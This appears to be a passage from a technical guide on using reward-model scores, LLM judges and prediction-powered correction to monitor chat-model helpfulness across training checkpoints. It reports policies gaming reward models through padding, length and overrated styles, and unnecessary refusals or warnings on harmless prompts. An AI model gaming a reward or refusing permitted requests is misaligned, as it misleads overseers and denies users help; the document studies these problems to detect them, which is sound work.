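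In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) measured how much the training data matters by training 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. The table shows how often the models made the right choice on XSTest, which contains both harmless prompts that sound dangerous and dangerous prompts.

| Training data | Harmless prompts: answer scored above refusal | Dangerous prompts: refusal scored above answer |
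|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |

The models trained on both kinds of data scored a refusal above a proper answer on more than a third of the harmless prompts. A safety team using such a model could miss many of the unnecessary refusals it is meant to detect. The models' scores were also closer to zero, even when they ranked the responses correctly, so a given change in behavior would move the curve less. These were small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, and larger ones may separate the two goals better. Starling-RM-34B, for example, did well on similar harmless prompts despite being trained on mixed rankings.

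It may be hard to extract a clean helpfulness score from a mixed reward model once it is trained. Tanwar and Atanasova found that about half of the neurons most active for one goal, helpfulness or harmlessness, were also among the most active for the other. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, activity from a helpfulness-only model and from a harmlessness-only model tended to push its choices on safety tasks in opposite directions. This is another reason to have the ranker consider only helpfulness.

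However, reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than those trained only on harmlessness when tested on pairs designed to catch answers that look helpful but don't follow the instructions. On one set, they chose correctly 23% of the time, compared with 65% for the harmlessness-only models. A team that trains a reward model only on helpfulness should include some polished but wrong answers in the rankings and test for this weakness.

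A helpfulness-only model is also unsuitable for dangerous prompts, because it would lower the policy's score for each correct refusal. Those prompts belong in a separate set with its own safety test. On the other two sets, ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the safety team should count refusals as well as plot the scores. A language model or a simple classifier can count them, but someone should also read a sample of the answers in case the policy has begun to evade questions without openly refusing.

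## How well the score agrees with judges and people

Teams usually defend a proxy score by pointing out that the reward model agrees with people, or with a judge that agrees with people. Agreement can be measured on single responses, pairs of responses or whole models, and high agreement on one doesn't guarantee high agreement on the others.

The score can agree with judges and people about single responses, pairs of responses, or whole models. For single responses, higher scores should go with higher ratings, even when the responses answer different prompts. For pairs, the response that judges or people prefer should get the higher score when both answer the same prompt. For whole models, the ranking by average score or win rate should match the ranking by judges or people. A helpfulness curve requires agreement about whole models, because each checkpoint is a separate model.

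### Why the three can differ

A reward model can order every pair correctly and still measure the helpfulness of single responses poorly, because of the prompt offset. Suppose the score is helpfulness plus the offset. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1 across all responses, and the offset has a standard deviation of 2 and is uncorrelated with helpfulness. The correlation between score and helpfulness is then 1/√(1² + 2²), or about 0.45.

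It can also get many pairs wrong and still rank models correctly. Suppose it picks the better answer with probability a on every prompt, regardless of which model wrote it. Then

win rate by score − 50% = (2a − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

If a is 60%, a true win rate of 80% shrinks to 56%. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is 1.6 points, so the reward model will almost always identify the better model. A true win rate of 55%, which is more typical of two checkpoints, shrinks to 51%. That one-point lead would need about 10,000 prompts to reach two standard errors.

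Errors that favor one checkpoint are more dangerous, because adding prompts doesn't correct them. Suppose the newer checkpoint writes longer answers and is slightly worse, with a true win rate of 45%. The reward model favors longer answers, so it is right on 90% of the prompts where the newer checkpoint's answer is better but on only 60% of those where the older one's is better. Its overall accuracy is 74%, yet it gives the newer checkpoint a win rate of 62.5%.

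### Llama 2 and its human raters

While developing Llama 2 Chat in 2023, Meta trained the model on human preferences in five rounds. In each round, the team used the scores of its latest reward models as a proxy to compare candidate versions. People evaluated only the major versions, and *Llama 2* gives cost and speed as the reasons.

To check the scores, Meta had three annotators rate answers to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale. The paper describes the reward models as well calibrated with these ratings and concludes that their scores are meaningful for single responses, even though training used only pairs. Calibration is a fairly weak kind of agreement, because the average rating can rise smoothly with the score while individual ratings at each score vary widely.

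The team also took two precautions against drift. It scored the answers with a second, more general reward model trained on a variety of open preference data, and found that the two models' scores did not diverge. In each new round of annotation, it drew responses from both the new version and its predecessor, so annotators compared the two versions as part of their ordinary work.

Meta's own reward models gave Llama 2 Chat a larger advantage over ChatGPT than GPT-4 did, although the final version still won more than 60% of GPT-4's comparisons. Human raters gave it a smaller advantage. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it won 53% of those that weren't ties. The evaluations used different prompts, so these figures don't measure the bias of each evaluator. But one would expect this order after several rounds of training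 against the reward models.

People found some declines in quality only by reading the answers. The third version of the model was worse at writing rhyming lines than earlier versions, even though the models had been improving overall. The developers fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

Human ratings are also less reliable for close comparisons. Agreement among Meta's raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was lower for models of similar quality. Agreement on checkpoints from one run would probably be at the lower end, so a disagreement between a few raters and the proxy score is weak evidence against either.

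### A blind check from August 2026

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives exact figures for single responses and pairs. Researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University trained small Qwen3 models on math and then on chat. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied the training signal for chat and measured the result on 250 validation prompts.

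To test the reward score, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate 240 responses to 60 prompts on a five-point scale for correctness and instruction following. They withheld the reward scores and the names of the models from it. Across all responses, the Spearman correlation between score and rating was 0.399, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.53. Among pairs of responses to the same prompt that had different ratings, the score and the rating put 74.8% in the same order, with an interval from 66% to 82%.

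These two results are more consistent than they seem. If scores and ratings followed bell curves, a Spearman correlation of 0.4 would mean agreement on about 64% of pairs drawn from the whole collection. Agreement within prompts was higher, as expected if prompt offsets make comparisons across prompts less reliable. But leaving out tied ratings also removes many close pairs, so the offsets may not explain the whole difference.

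Longer responses tended to get lower scores, with a correlation of −0.34. The researchers take this as a sign that the reward model wasn't simply rewarding length. That seems fair, though the correlation was calculated across responses to different prompts.

The score's agreement on pairs is good enough to be useful, but the chat scores give reason for caution about using it to judge whole models. The table shows average scores on the same validation prompts before and after chat training without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

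| Policy | Before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −12.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −8.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −5.1 | 49.1 |

Before chat training, larger models score higher. Afterward, the smallest model scores far higher than the others. It trained for 800 steps and the others for 600, but a third more training seems unlikely to have made it much more helpful than a model nearly seven times its size. It more likely learned a writing style that the reward model scores too highly. The blind ratings could have tested this, but the published figures pool all the responses instead of ranking the models.

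The paper also includes a long answer about the most pressing issues facing humanity, written by a 0.6B model trained with the paper's method. The reward model gave it 39.0. The answer is tidy, with headings, solutions and many percentages, but it misstates the European Union's 2030 target of a 55% cut in emissions as 55% renewable energy.

### Starling on AlpacaEval's prompts

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used a method similar to the safety team's. They scored answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts after every 500 steps of reinforcement learning, using Starling-RM-34B, the larger of the two reward models trained on Nectar. In most runs, they used Starling only to monitor training and treated its score as ground truth, while the policy learned from simple formulas they had written.

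One formula rewarded only length. When a policy was trained on it, Starling's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising. The decline looks justified, because the trained policy's answers averaged 351 tokens, up from 126, and the share of sentences that GPT-4 rated as relevant to the question fell from 86% to 77%. A reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings can therefore detect at least this crude kind of damage when the policy isn't trained on its score.

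GPT-4's judgments of the same policy were mixed. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.9% to 16.9% after reinforcement learning. It also beat the starting policy on Vicuna-Bench, another judged test, with a score of 67.5%, but its MT-Bench grade fell from 3.9 to 3.4. A judge can be wrong when it disagrees with a proxy score.

Adding a penalty for repetition and a reward for relevance made the formulas follow Starling's score much more closely. For questions with a fixed answer, the best formula also rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead of length. Across the checkpoints of a run, its Spearman correlation with Starling's score was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on the training data. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because two scores that both rise steadily will have a correlation near 1 even if they measure different things. A more demanding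 test would compare the changes between neighboring checkpoints.

Kim and Seo also trained policies directly on Starling's score. With one starting model, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 23% to 44%, the largest gain of any reward they tried. But the same policy's score on a collection of conventional language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3. That score measures overlap with short reference answers, so part of the drop may only reflect wordier answers. Still, a paragraph is less helpful to a user who asks for a one-word label, and neither Starling's score nor the AlpacaEval win rate reflected this.

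### Reward wins that GPT-4 did not confirm

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) also used Nectar's prompts as a test set in *RED*, which introduced a way to divide a response's reward among its tokens. They compared each trained policy with its fine-tuned starting model twice, once by reward score and once with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO and RLOO in the table are reinforcement learning methods.

| Policy | Wins by reward score | GPT-4: wins | GPT-4: ties | GPT-4: losses |
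|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, PPO | 91% | 33.5% | 35% | 31.5% |
| Llama 7B, PPO with RED | 98% | 59.5% | 20% | 20.5% |
| Llama 7B, RLOO with RED | 81% | 42% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | 69% | 38% | 36.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 59% | 10.5% | 6.5% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PPO | 70% | 28.5% | 49.5% | 22% |

The first policy had a higher reward score than its starting model on 91% of prompts, but GPT-4's judgments showed almost no difference between the two. In the fifth row, the reward score improved modestly, but GPT-4 preferred the old model eight times as often as the new one, so a team that relied on the score would have kept a policy it should have discarded.

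The GPT-4 percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons per row and a margin of error of up to seven points. Noise could therefore explain small differences between rows, but not the results for the first and fifth policies.

GPT-4 produced Nectar's labels, though the paper describes them as human. If the reward model learned from those labels, it should have been easier for it to agree with a GPT-4 judge. The DPO policy wasn't trained against the score, so its 59% may instead reflect how closely its responses resemble those the reward model had learned to prefer.

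On a second task, summarizing Reddit posts, the reward score and GPT-4 agreed more closely. PPO with Llama 3 had a win rate of 86% by reward score and 79% according to GPT-4. DPO was again less consistent. With the older Llama, its win rate was 54% by reward score but 64.5% according to GPT-4, so the reward score can also understate an improvement. A reward model's agreement with a judge on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another.

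### Ranking 20 models by human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made the largest direct comparison with people in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations. They collected 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of answers by 20 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o. Each reward model scored both answers in every pair. They measured how often it agreed with the vote, then ranked the 20 models by its choices and compared that ranking with the human one. Because the reward models only compared answers to the same prompt, the per-prompt offsets in the scores canceled.

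| Evaluator | Agreement on pairs | Spearman, all prompts | Spearman, easy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions | 67.7% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 58.9% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
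| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the fewest votes, but its mistakes mostly averaged out, so it ranked the models almost as well as GPT-4o did. Always choosing the longer answer matched more votes but produced a nearly useless ranking, because the mistakes all favored the models that write the most.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's low accuracy on pairs still made it worse at telling models apart. On hard prompts, it could separate only 38% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It ranked the models roughly correctly, but it would need many more prompts to distinguish close competitors.

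The Starling models' agreement with the votes was 17 to 18 points lower in Frick and colleagues' test than in their developers' own. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong models, whose answers are harder to tell apart. Length also seems to contribute, since Starling-RM-34B agreed with users only 39% of the time when they preferred the shorter answer.

Starling-RM-34B ranked models much less accurately on the easy prompts, which matter most to a team whose users ask everyday questions. With only 20 models, a gap such as 0.81 against 0.88 could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4o's 0.94 and Starling-RM-34B's 0.61 is large. A reward model that seems accurate on a general set of prompts can be much worse on simple requests, where unnecessary refusals would annoy people most.

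The 20 models came from many developers. Frick and colleagues also tested answers that resemble each other more closely, by drawing 32 responses from one model to each of about 2,500 questions with checkable answers in math, science, coding and similar subjects. They measured how well the scores separated correct responses from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Athene-RM-70B reached 0.68, Starling-RM-34B 0.58 and Starling-RM-7B-alpha 0.50. Correctness is only part of helpfulness, but these low figures suggest that the scores may also be poor at distinguishing neighboring checkpoints, which write similar answers too.

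### A good teacher is not always a good gauge

Most studies that evaluate reward models test whether a policy trained on the reward model turns out well. A team that uses a reward model to monitor training needs to know whether it accurately scores policies that were trained on something else.

Frick and colleagues tested both abilities on the same reward models. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each of nine reward models to pick the best response to every prompt, then paired that response with a random one of the others. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO and released the nine trained models anonymously on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes on them and a few models without this training. The original Llama scored 1178. The table shows five of the nine.

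| Reward model | Agreement on pairs | Spearman over 20 models | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked other developers' models very well, but the policy trained with it was no better than the untrained Llama. OffsetBias ranked the 20 models much less accurately, yet training with it produced a clear improvement. Across all nine reward models, the Arena scores correlate at 0.71 with accuracy on pairs and at −0.05 with the Spearman figures. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

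The experiment supports choosing a reward model for training by its accuracy, as LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests. It doesn't show that rank correlation is useless. LMArena's other suggestion, to use rank correlation for evaluation, wasn't tested because nobody used the nine reward models to rank the nine policies.

Ranking models and choosing among one model's responses overlap when the models are checkpoints of one run. In the training experiment, every reward model had to choose among 16 responses from the same policy, and the answers of neighboring checkpoints may be nearly as alike. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B may be good at telling GPT-4o's answers from a weaker model's but bad at telling two of Llama's answers apart. It reached only 0.55 on the questions with checkable answers. A team should therefore want both a high rank correlation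 and reasonable accuracy on pairs of its own policy's responses.

In 2023, *Llama 2* stated that, other things being equal, a better reward model would translate directly into a better chat model. But Frick and colleagues later found that among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse policies. Their best predictor of policy quality was a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, with a correlation of 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. Weak spots matter less when the reward model is used only to measure helpfulness, as long as the policy doesn't happen to move toward them.

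Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined the link between accuracy and training results under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated

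gold-score gain from training on the imperfect model / gold-score gain from training on the gold model

A ratio of 0.6 means that the imperfect reward model produced 60% of the possible improvement. Reward models' accuracy on pairs had a Spearman correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

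The kind of prompt also mattered. With best-of-n, accuracy on math pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with results on math prompts, while accuracy on any other category had a correlation of at most 0.34. Reinforcement learning showed no such pattern, possibly because training on one kind of prompt affects the others. The best-of-n result is probably more relevant to using a reward model as a measure of helpfulness, since scoring fixed answers doesn't change the policy. This result is a good reason to test the reward model on requests like those in the proxy-score set.

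Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results and are a helpful but less complete guide to reinforcement learning results. For training, they advise choosing a reward model built from the same family of models as the policy, because the policy may otherwise perform much worse. For measuring helpfulness, a reward model from another family may be better, since it is less likely to share the policy's biases and weaknesses.

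Their benchmark also shows a weakness that matters for both uses. In one category, the reward model must pick the only one of four responses that obeys an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B Llama version, the best performer overall, was right 66% of the time, and several other leading reward models were right only 37% to 50% of the time. A policy could therefore become noticeably worse at following such instructions with little effect on its proxy score.

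### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a proxy score on seen prompts with AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard results at every checkpoint of a run. Kim and Seo scored the checkpoints on AlpacaEval's prompts but used GPT-4 to judge only selected policies. Rufus-Air reports win rates from a judge only for the beginning and end of a stage, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton used another reward model in place of the judge. The case for using seen prompts to rank checkpoints therefore rests on inference from other kinds of agreement.

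A simple way to run the comparison would be to save 20 checkpoints from each of three runs: one that improves steadily, one that starts refusing harmless requests, and one that includes DPO on the reward model's rankings. The team could then plot the seen-prompt score, the held-out score and the judged win rate for each checkpoint. The comparison needs a run in which helpfulness falls, because almost any measure will look good if helpfulness and the scores only rise.

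Noise in the judged benchmark would lower the correlation, and having only 20 checkpoints would make it imprecise. Suppose the checkpoints' true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the benchmark adds an independent random error to each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A perfect proxy would then have an expected correlation of 2/√(2² + 1.5²), or 0.8, with the benchmark. With 20 checkpoints, the 95% interval around a measured 0.8 would run from about 0.55 to 0.92, so the team couldn't tell whether a proxy that measured 0.8 was better than one that measured 0.7.

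At $1 per million tokens, judging all 60 checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2 would cost about $60, far less than the training runs themselves.

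## Correcting the score with a small judged sample, and when to run the full evaluation

A team can score every answer with a reward model and have a judge read only a random sample. It can then use the judge's scores on that sample to correct the reward model's average.

### The correction

Reward scores and a judge's verdicts are on different scales, so the team first calibrates the proxy. Using earlier judged comparisons, it fits a curve that turns the score difference between a new answer and the starting checkpoint's answer into the probability that the judge prefers the new one. The corrected win rate is then

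average calibrated proxy over all prompts + average of (verdict − calibrated proxy) over the judged prompts

Suppose the calibrated proxy predicts an average win rate of 58% over 1,000 prompts. The judge compares the answers to 200 of them, chosen at random, and prefers the new answer 52% of the time. The proxy's average prediction for those 200 is 57%, which is 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 points from 58% gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

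Statisticians have called this prediction-powered inference since 2023, but the idea is older. Survey statisticians know the same formula as the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that the judged sample has to be representative, but the proxy doesn't have to be good. Even a bad proxy works because its average over a random sample equals its average over all prompts, apart from chance, so the two cancel and leave the judge's average.

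### How many judge calls it saves

A bad proxy can still make the estimate noisier, so the usual version multiplies the proxy by a weight w. With M prompts, n of them judged, the variance of the corrected average is

σ_Y²/n + (1/n − 1/M) × (w²σ_f² − 2w × Cov(Y, f))

Here Y is the judge's verdict and f the calibrated proxy, σ_Y² and σ_f² are their variances across prompts, and Cov(Y, f) is their covariance. The first term is the variance from using the judged sample alone. The second is smallest when w = Cov(Y, f)/σ_f², the slope of the line that best predicts the verdict from the proxy. If ρ is the correlation between the two, the variance becomes

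(σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/M)]

When the team judges only a small share of its prompts, n/M is close to zero and the variance falls to about 1 − ρ² times its original value. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the same rule and use it to calculate sample sizes. The last column below shows how many judged prompts, combined with the proxy, would give the same precision as 500 judged prompts without it.

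| Correlation between proxy and verdict | Variance left | Judged prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 480 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 420 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 320 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 180 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 95 |

The blind check of August 2026 found a correlation of about 0.4 for single responses. At a correlation of 0.4, the proxy saves 80 out of 500 judge calls, worth about $1 at 1,200 tokens per call and $10 per million tokens.

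For a comparison of two checkpoints, the relevant correlation is between the change in score and the judge's preference. Chen and colleagues note that it can be much higher or lower than the correlation for single answers, so a team has to measure it on its own judged pairs. Pairwise accuracy gives a rough estimate. If wins and losses are equally common and the scorer errs equally often on each, its correlation with the verdicts is 2a − 1, where a is the probability that it picks the judge's favorite. An accuracy of 70% therefore gives a correlation of 0.4, and a correlation of 0.8 requires an accuracy of 90%.

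Strong language models don't reach that level of agreement with human verdicts. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. By the same rough rule, using it to supplement human votes would reduce the number of votes needed by about 13%.

A better correction formula won't greatly reduce the number of trusted labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can reduce that number by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), unless it also models how the scores depend on the prompt. Here ρ is the correlation between the automatic judge's scores and the trusted labels. They also show that the factor is at most two when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at the task.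 In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A reward model with 75% accuracy on evenly matched checkpoints has a correlation of about 0.5, which gives a factor of only 1.33.

The correction is still worth making, because it removes bias even when it saves few calls. Dorner and colleagues show that a scorer with 90% agreement can misstate a model's average by up to 10 points in either direction. They also replaced the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct. This drastically changed the order of the top ten models.

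### Drawing and using the judged sample

The weight w has to be estimated from judged data, and the estimate is poor when the sample is small. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues calculate that the correction beats the judged sample alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of judged prompts. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 prompts and 0.10 for 100, so with a few hundred, the correction should help unless the correlation is very weak.

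Using the same verdicts to set the weight and compute the average also makes the margin of error look too small. In one of their tests, with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. They fix this by splitting the judged sample in half, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. A team that judges samples throughout a run can more simply take the weight from earlier checkpoints.

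Prompts where something looks wrong don't represent the rest, so the team should read them separately and keep them out of the correction. It can judge more prompts of one kind if it decides the shares in advance and weights the results to account for them. The safety team would therefore draw separate samples from ordinary requests and from harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found that correcting each group separately gave considerably narrower confidence intervals than a single correction.

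### Causal Judge Evaluation

The most detailed test of this approach on chat models comes from Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Their cheap scorer was a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, instead of a reward model, and GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels at about 16 times the price. They compared five policies on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts:

- Llama 3.3 70B
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
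- the same model with another system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a policy that gave confusing, unhelpful answers on purpose

GPT-4.1 nano scored every answer. Using a random share of the first policy's answers, the researchers fitted a curve to predict GPT-5's scores from GPT-4.1 nano's, constrained so that a higher nano score never predicts a lower GPT-5 score. A second version also used answer length. To estimate a policy's quality, they averaged the calibrated scores and added the mean error on the labeled answers.

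With GPT-5 labels for 5% of the prompts, the method put 99% of the policy pairs in the right order. This cost $4.05, compared with $55 for labeling every prompt. Its average accuracy across all sample sizes and label shares was 94%, which Landesberg and Narayan consider more representative. The raw scores had already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, and four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad policy, so calibration improved an easy ranking only slightly.

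Calibration made a much larger difference to the margins of error. Intervals calculated from the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Intervals from the calibrated scores contained it about 95% of the time when the curve was refitted on thousands of random resamples of the data, but only 15% to 52% of the time when the fitted curve was treated as exact. With 1,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them, about 90% of the uncertainty came from fitting the curve, so scoring more answers would have helped very little.

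Reusing one curve for all five policies makes the whole evaluation about 14 times cheaper than full labeling. Labeling 5% of each policy's answers would make it only about 9 times cheaper. To test whether reuse was justified, Landesberg and Narayan checked the curve's mean error on labeled answers from each of the other four policies. The curve held for three of them. For the unhelpful policy, it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it still ranked that policy last.

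The prompts were identical for all five policies, so the failure came from a change in the answers that the cheap scores didn't reflect. Training changes answers too, so a curve fitted at the start of a run may stop working halfway through. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking for this with 50 to 200 expensive labels per policy. If the check fails, they advise refitting the curve for that policy or not reporting a level.

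Including length in the curve raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 92% to 94%. Doing so uses the judged sample to estimate how much credit a long answer deserves, which is safer than assuming that length is always a bias. In Nectar, for example, longer answers tend to have better GPT-4 rankings. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing the effect of length there reduced the share of the two best answers found from 58% to 52%.

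### A judged validation set instead of a proxy

A team can also skip the reward model and judge a few hundred answers at each checkpoint. *RRC* ran its AlpacaEval 2 checks on 500 validation prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, with reference answers written by GPT-4o. Its reward models supplied the training signal, so a separate judge was the better choice. For the final results, it used GPT-5 as the evaluator.

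A check that compares responses on 500 prompts, at 1,200 tokens per comparison, takes 600,000 tokens. That costs $6 per checkpoint at $10 per million tokens, or $0.60 at $1 per million. The standard error of the win rate is about two percentage points. The check doesn't rely on a calibration curve that a change in the policy's style could invalidate.

Validation prompts that resemble the training prompts can show when training has stopped improving responses to such prompts, but they are less informative about other requests. The safety team trains on dangerous requests, so a validation set drawn the same way would contain none of the everyday questions the team is worried about. The team should use recent prompts from its users instead.

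With 500 judged prompts per checkpoint, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgments barely makes the helpfulness estimate more precise. The proxy is more useful between judged checkpoints, where it can show a sudden change within minutes and with almost no compute.

### A schedule

For a run with 20 checkpoints and 1,000 held-out prompts, a reasonable plan is:

| When | What to run | Judge tokens |
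|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | Proxy score, answer length and refusal count on all prompts | None |
| At the start, at every fifth checkpoint, and when score and length rise together | A judge on 200 random prompts, in both orders | About 0.5 million each time |
| At the end, for two finalists | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with a different judge | About 7 million in total |

The first judged sample is a null test that compares two sets of answers from the starting checkpoint, so the win rate should be close to 50%. These comparisons also provide the first calibration curve, because two answers to the same prompt often differ in quality even when one model wrote both.

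The regular samples catch slow drift between the proxy's scores and the judge's. Using the same 200 prompts each time makes the trend easier to see, but the team should check any surprising result on other prompts. The extra sample is for the most common warning sign, which is that answers get longer by, say, 10% while the proxy score rises. A jump in refusals is an equally good reason to call the judge early.

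The final evaluation needs a judge that didn't act as the ranker, grade the samples or help train the policy. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that an evaluation loses its meaning once systems learn to imitate the judge, and choosing checkpoints by one judge's preferences for weeks moves the policy some way toward that. The judge also shouldn't be the policy itself. In a coding test by Landesberg and Narayan, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs even after calibration. Any published claim about helpfulness should rest on the final evaluation, because readers can compare a benchmark result with those of other models but have little to compare a private score with.

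With one extra sample, the plan uses about 10 million judge tokens, compared with 70 million for running both benchmarks at every checkpoint. That saves $600 at $10 per million tokens, but only $60 at $1 per million. The plan makes more sense for hundreds of checkpoints, or when people do the judging, since 200 comparisons at five minutes each take a person about 17 hours.

### When the proxy rises and the judge disagrees

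Suppose the safety team follows this plan and gets the results below. The starting checkpoint's answers averaged 300 tokens, and all win rates compare against those answers.

| | Step 250 | Step 500 | Step 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 305 | 320 | 410 |
| Calibrated proxy, all 1,000 prompts | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| Calibrated proxy, 200 judged prompts | 52% | 55% | 57% |
| Judge, the same 200 prompts | 54% | 53% | 45% |
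| Corrected win rate | 54% | 52% | 46% |

The team hadn't planned to judge step 650 but did so because score and length were rising together. The proxy now overestimates the judge's win rate by 12 points. With a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of that gap is about 3.2 points, so the calibration has clearly failed.

It is less certain that the policy has become worse than it was at the start, because the corrected win rate is 46%, plus or minus about 6.5 points, and that range includes 50%. The team therefore has the judge compare answers on 400 of the other 800 prompts, leaving out the first 200 because their low result prompted the check. The win rate is 44%, plus or minus about five points, so the answers are worse by this judge's standard.

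Next, someone should read the prompts and answers where the score rose most but the judge preferred the old answer. Perhaps the new answers open with a safety warning and repeat it at the end. The judge could also be wrong, so a person should compare about 50 pairs without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. Judges usually favor longer answers, so a preference for the shorter ones here is more believable.

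If the reader agrees with the judge, the team should:

1. Keep step 500 as the best checkpoint so far, and judge steps 550 and 600 to find out where the decline began.
2. Stop using the proxy to compare checkpoints after step 500.
3. Look for the cause in the training data, such as refusal examples full of warnings, and resume from step 500 once it is fixed.
4. Have the ranker order answers from steps 500 and 650, add these rankings to the reward model's training data and retrain it.
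5. Rescore all the saved answers with the new reward model and calibrate it again on judged prompts.

The proxy score's error was 2 points at step 500 and 12 at step 650, and nobody knows what it will be at step 700. Subtracting 12 points from every later score would therefore be a mistake.

If the reward model had also supplied the training signal, the policy would probably have learned the padding because it raised the reward. In the third step, the team would then have to stop training earlier or change the reward before continuing.

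### What to disclose

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose 45 questions that researchers should answer when they use a language model as a judge. They cover the model's version and the date of access, the prompt, the way the final score is computed, the cost and the known limitations. Most apply equally to a reward model, but a proxy score also raises questions about its training data and its role in the run. A report that relies on one should give:

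- the reward model's name, version and base model, and its accuracy on held-out rankings
- the ranker, its instructions, and whether it is related to the policy or the judge
- whether the reward model or the policy, including its starting model, trained on the scored prompts, and the result of a split-half test if the reward model did
- whether the team used the score to monitor, to choose checkpoints, to tune settings or to train, and how many checkpoints and runs it compared
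- the number of prompts, the reference answers, and the mean difference and win rate with their margins of error
- the size of the judged sample, how the team drew it, which judge read it, and the corrected result
- the average answer length and the refusal rate before and after training

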